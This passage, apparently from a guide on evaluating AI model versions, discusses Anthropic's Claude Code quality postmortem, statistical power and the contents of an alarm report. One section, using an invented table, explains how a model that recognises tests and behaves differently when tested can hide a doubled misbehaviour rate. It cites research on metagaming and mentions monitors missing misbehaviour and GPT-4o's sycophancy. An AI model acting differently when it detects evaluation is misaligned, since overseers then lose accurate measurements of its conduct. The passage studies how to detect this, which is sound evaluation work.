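Half a year later, quality problems appeared again, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes them to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short.

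The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An evaluator who sees a broad shift therefore shouldn't assume it has a single cause. Splitting the traffic by product, setting and session type, and finding the date when each part began to change, could have separated the three changes.

An outsider testing the model through Anthropic's API would have found nothing, because none of the changes affected the API. Most of Anthropic's staff were little better placed, because they were using different builds from the public one (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated internal experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm its cause.

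The system prompt passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a problem only when they removed its lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One test then showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction to be brief. If that means three percentage points on a test that the model passes about half the time, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,400 tasks per version to detect the drop reliably.

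The lower reasoning effort was a different sort of failure, because internal tests correctly showed the direction of the change but Anthropic gave speed too much weight. The tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply and had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ points out that the postmortem does not confirm all of her claims, though the symptoms match well. Anthropic had also made the model's reasoning less visible in the interface, so a measure based on visible reasoning could have changed for that reason alone. A measure based on the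 order in which the model reads and edits files is less affected by such an interface change.

### When the model recognises the test

A flat indicator can be as misleading as a false alarm. In an invented example, a model never shows a certain behaviour in tests it recognises. The old version recognises 20% of the tests and shows the behaviour in 30 of every 100,000 replies in the rest. The new version recognises 60% and shows the behaviour in 60 of every 100,000 replies in the rest. The measured rate is 24 per 100,000 for both versions, even though the rate in unrecognised tests has doubled.

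| Invented example | Rate when the model does not recognise a test | Share of tests it recognises | Rate measured in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| New version | 60 | 60% | 24 |

The rate outside recognised tests has doubled, yet the measured log ratio is zero. If $a$ is the share of tests that a version recognises, the error in the log ratio is

$$\ln\frac{1 - a_{\text{new}}}{1 - a_{\text{old}}} = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} = -0.69 ,$$

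which exactly cancels the doubling. More test prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. If recognition affects most categories in this way, a robust summary offers no protection, because it discards only the categories that differ from the rest.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or supervised. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some of the training meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and later models. Newer versions may therefore recognise more tests than older ones, as in the example.

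Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's researchers were surprised to find that models with much metagaming heeded warnings *more* often in production, and their experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model believes is being tested. A model might ignore a warning that it takes for part of a puzzle. So the evaluator cannot correct the indicator by assuming that recognition always makes a model look better.

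Comparing each version's test rate with its live rate is a better check. In the example, if the model rarely mistakes live conversations for tests, the test rate is 80% of the live rate for the old version but only 40% for the new one. This fall suggests that the test has become less sensitive, even though its results have not changed. Looking only at test replies in which the model never mentions being tested is less reliable, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the remaining prompts may differ from the ones it recognised.

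Live evidence also has gaps. OpenAI notes that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when safeguards block an action, no one can see what the model would have done next. If live and test results disagree, the evaluator should rerun live conversations through both versions of the model before deciding which results to believe.

### What an alarm report should contain

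A reader who doubts the conclusion should be able to recalculate it from the report. For case A of the invented data, with invented results for the later checks, the report's main contents would fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry for case A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Trimmed mean 0.148, $p = 0.021$ against a limit of 0.025 |
| Size of the change | Average rise of 17% in the nine categories with working graders |
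| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 5% to 31% if errors are independent; from −4% to 42% if they have a correlation of 0.3 |
| Discarded categories | Category 10 (35 flags, then 7), because its grader failed the check fixed in advance; category 7 left out of the trimmed mean only |
| Weights | Equal, fixed before grading; any other weights for the nine categories also give a rise |
| Checks made | The current grader flags 7 of the 35 old replies in category 10; readers confirm 28 of 30 flags in the other categories; new prefixes give a rise of 14% |
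| Still open | Separate tests of the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting |

The second interval in the table includes zero, so reporting only the first would hide how much the conclusion depends on an assumption about correlations. Resampling whole users could settle whether that assumption holds.

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a *transition report* that documents a shift between two versions of a model, and ask that every claim in it be traceable to the data sets, prompts and settings behind it. For an alarm, that means keeping both versions' replies, the grader's prompt and its verdict on each reply. They also ask that claims match the strength of the evidence. Anthropic did this in its 2025 postmortem, describing the compiler bug as confirmed on Haiku 3.5 but only compatible with users' complaints about Opus 3. It said it could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back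 the change there anyway.

The report should also list checks that found nothing, so that readers can tell which causes the evaluator ruled out and which nobody examined. It should include the number of complaints that fit none of the categories, with a few examples, because a behaviour like GPT-4o's sycophancy would appear nowhere else.
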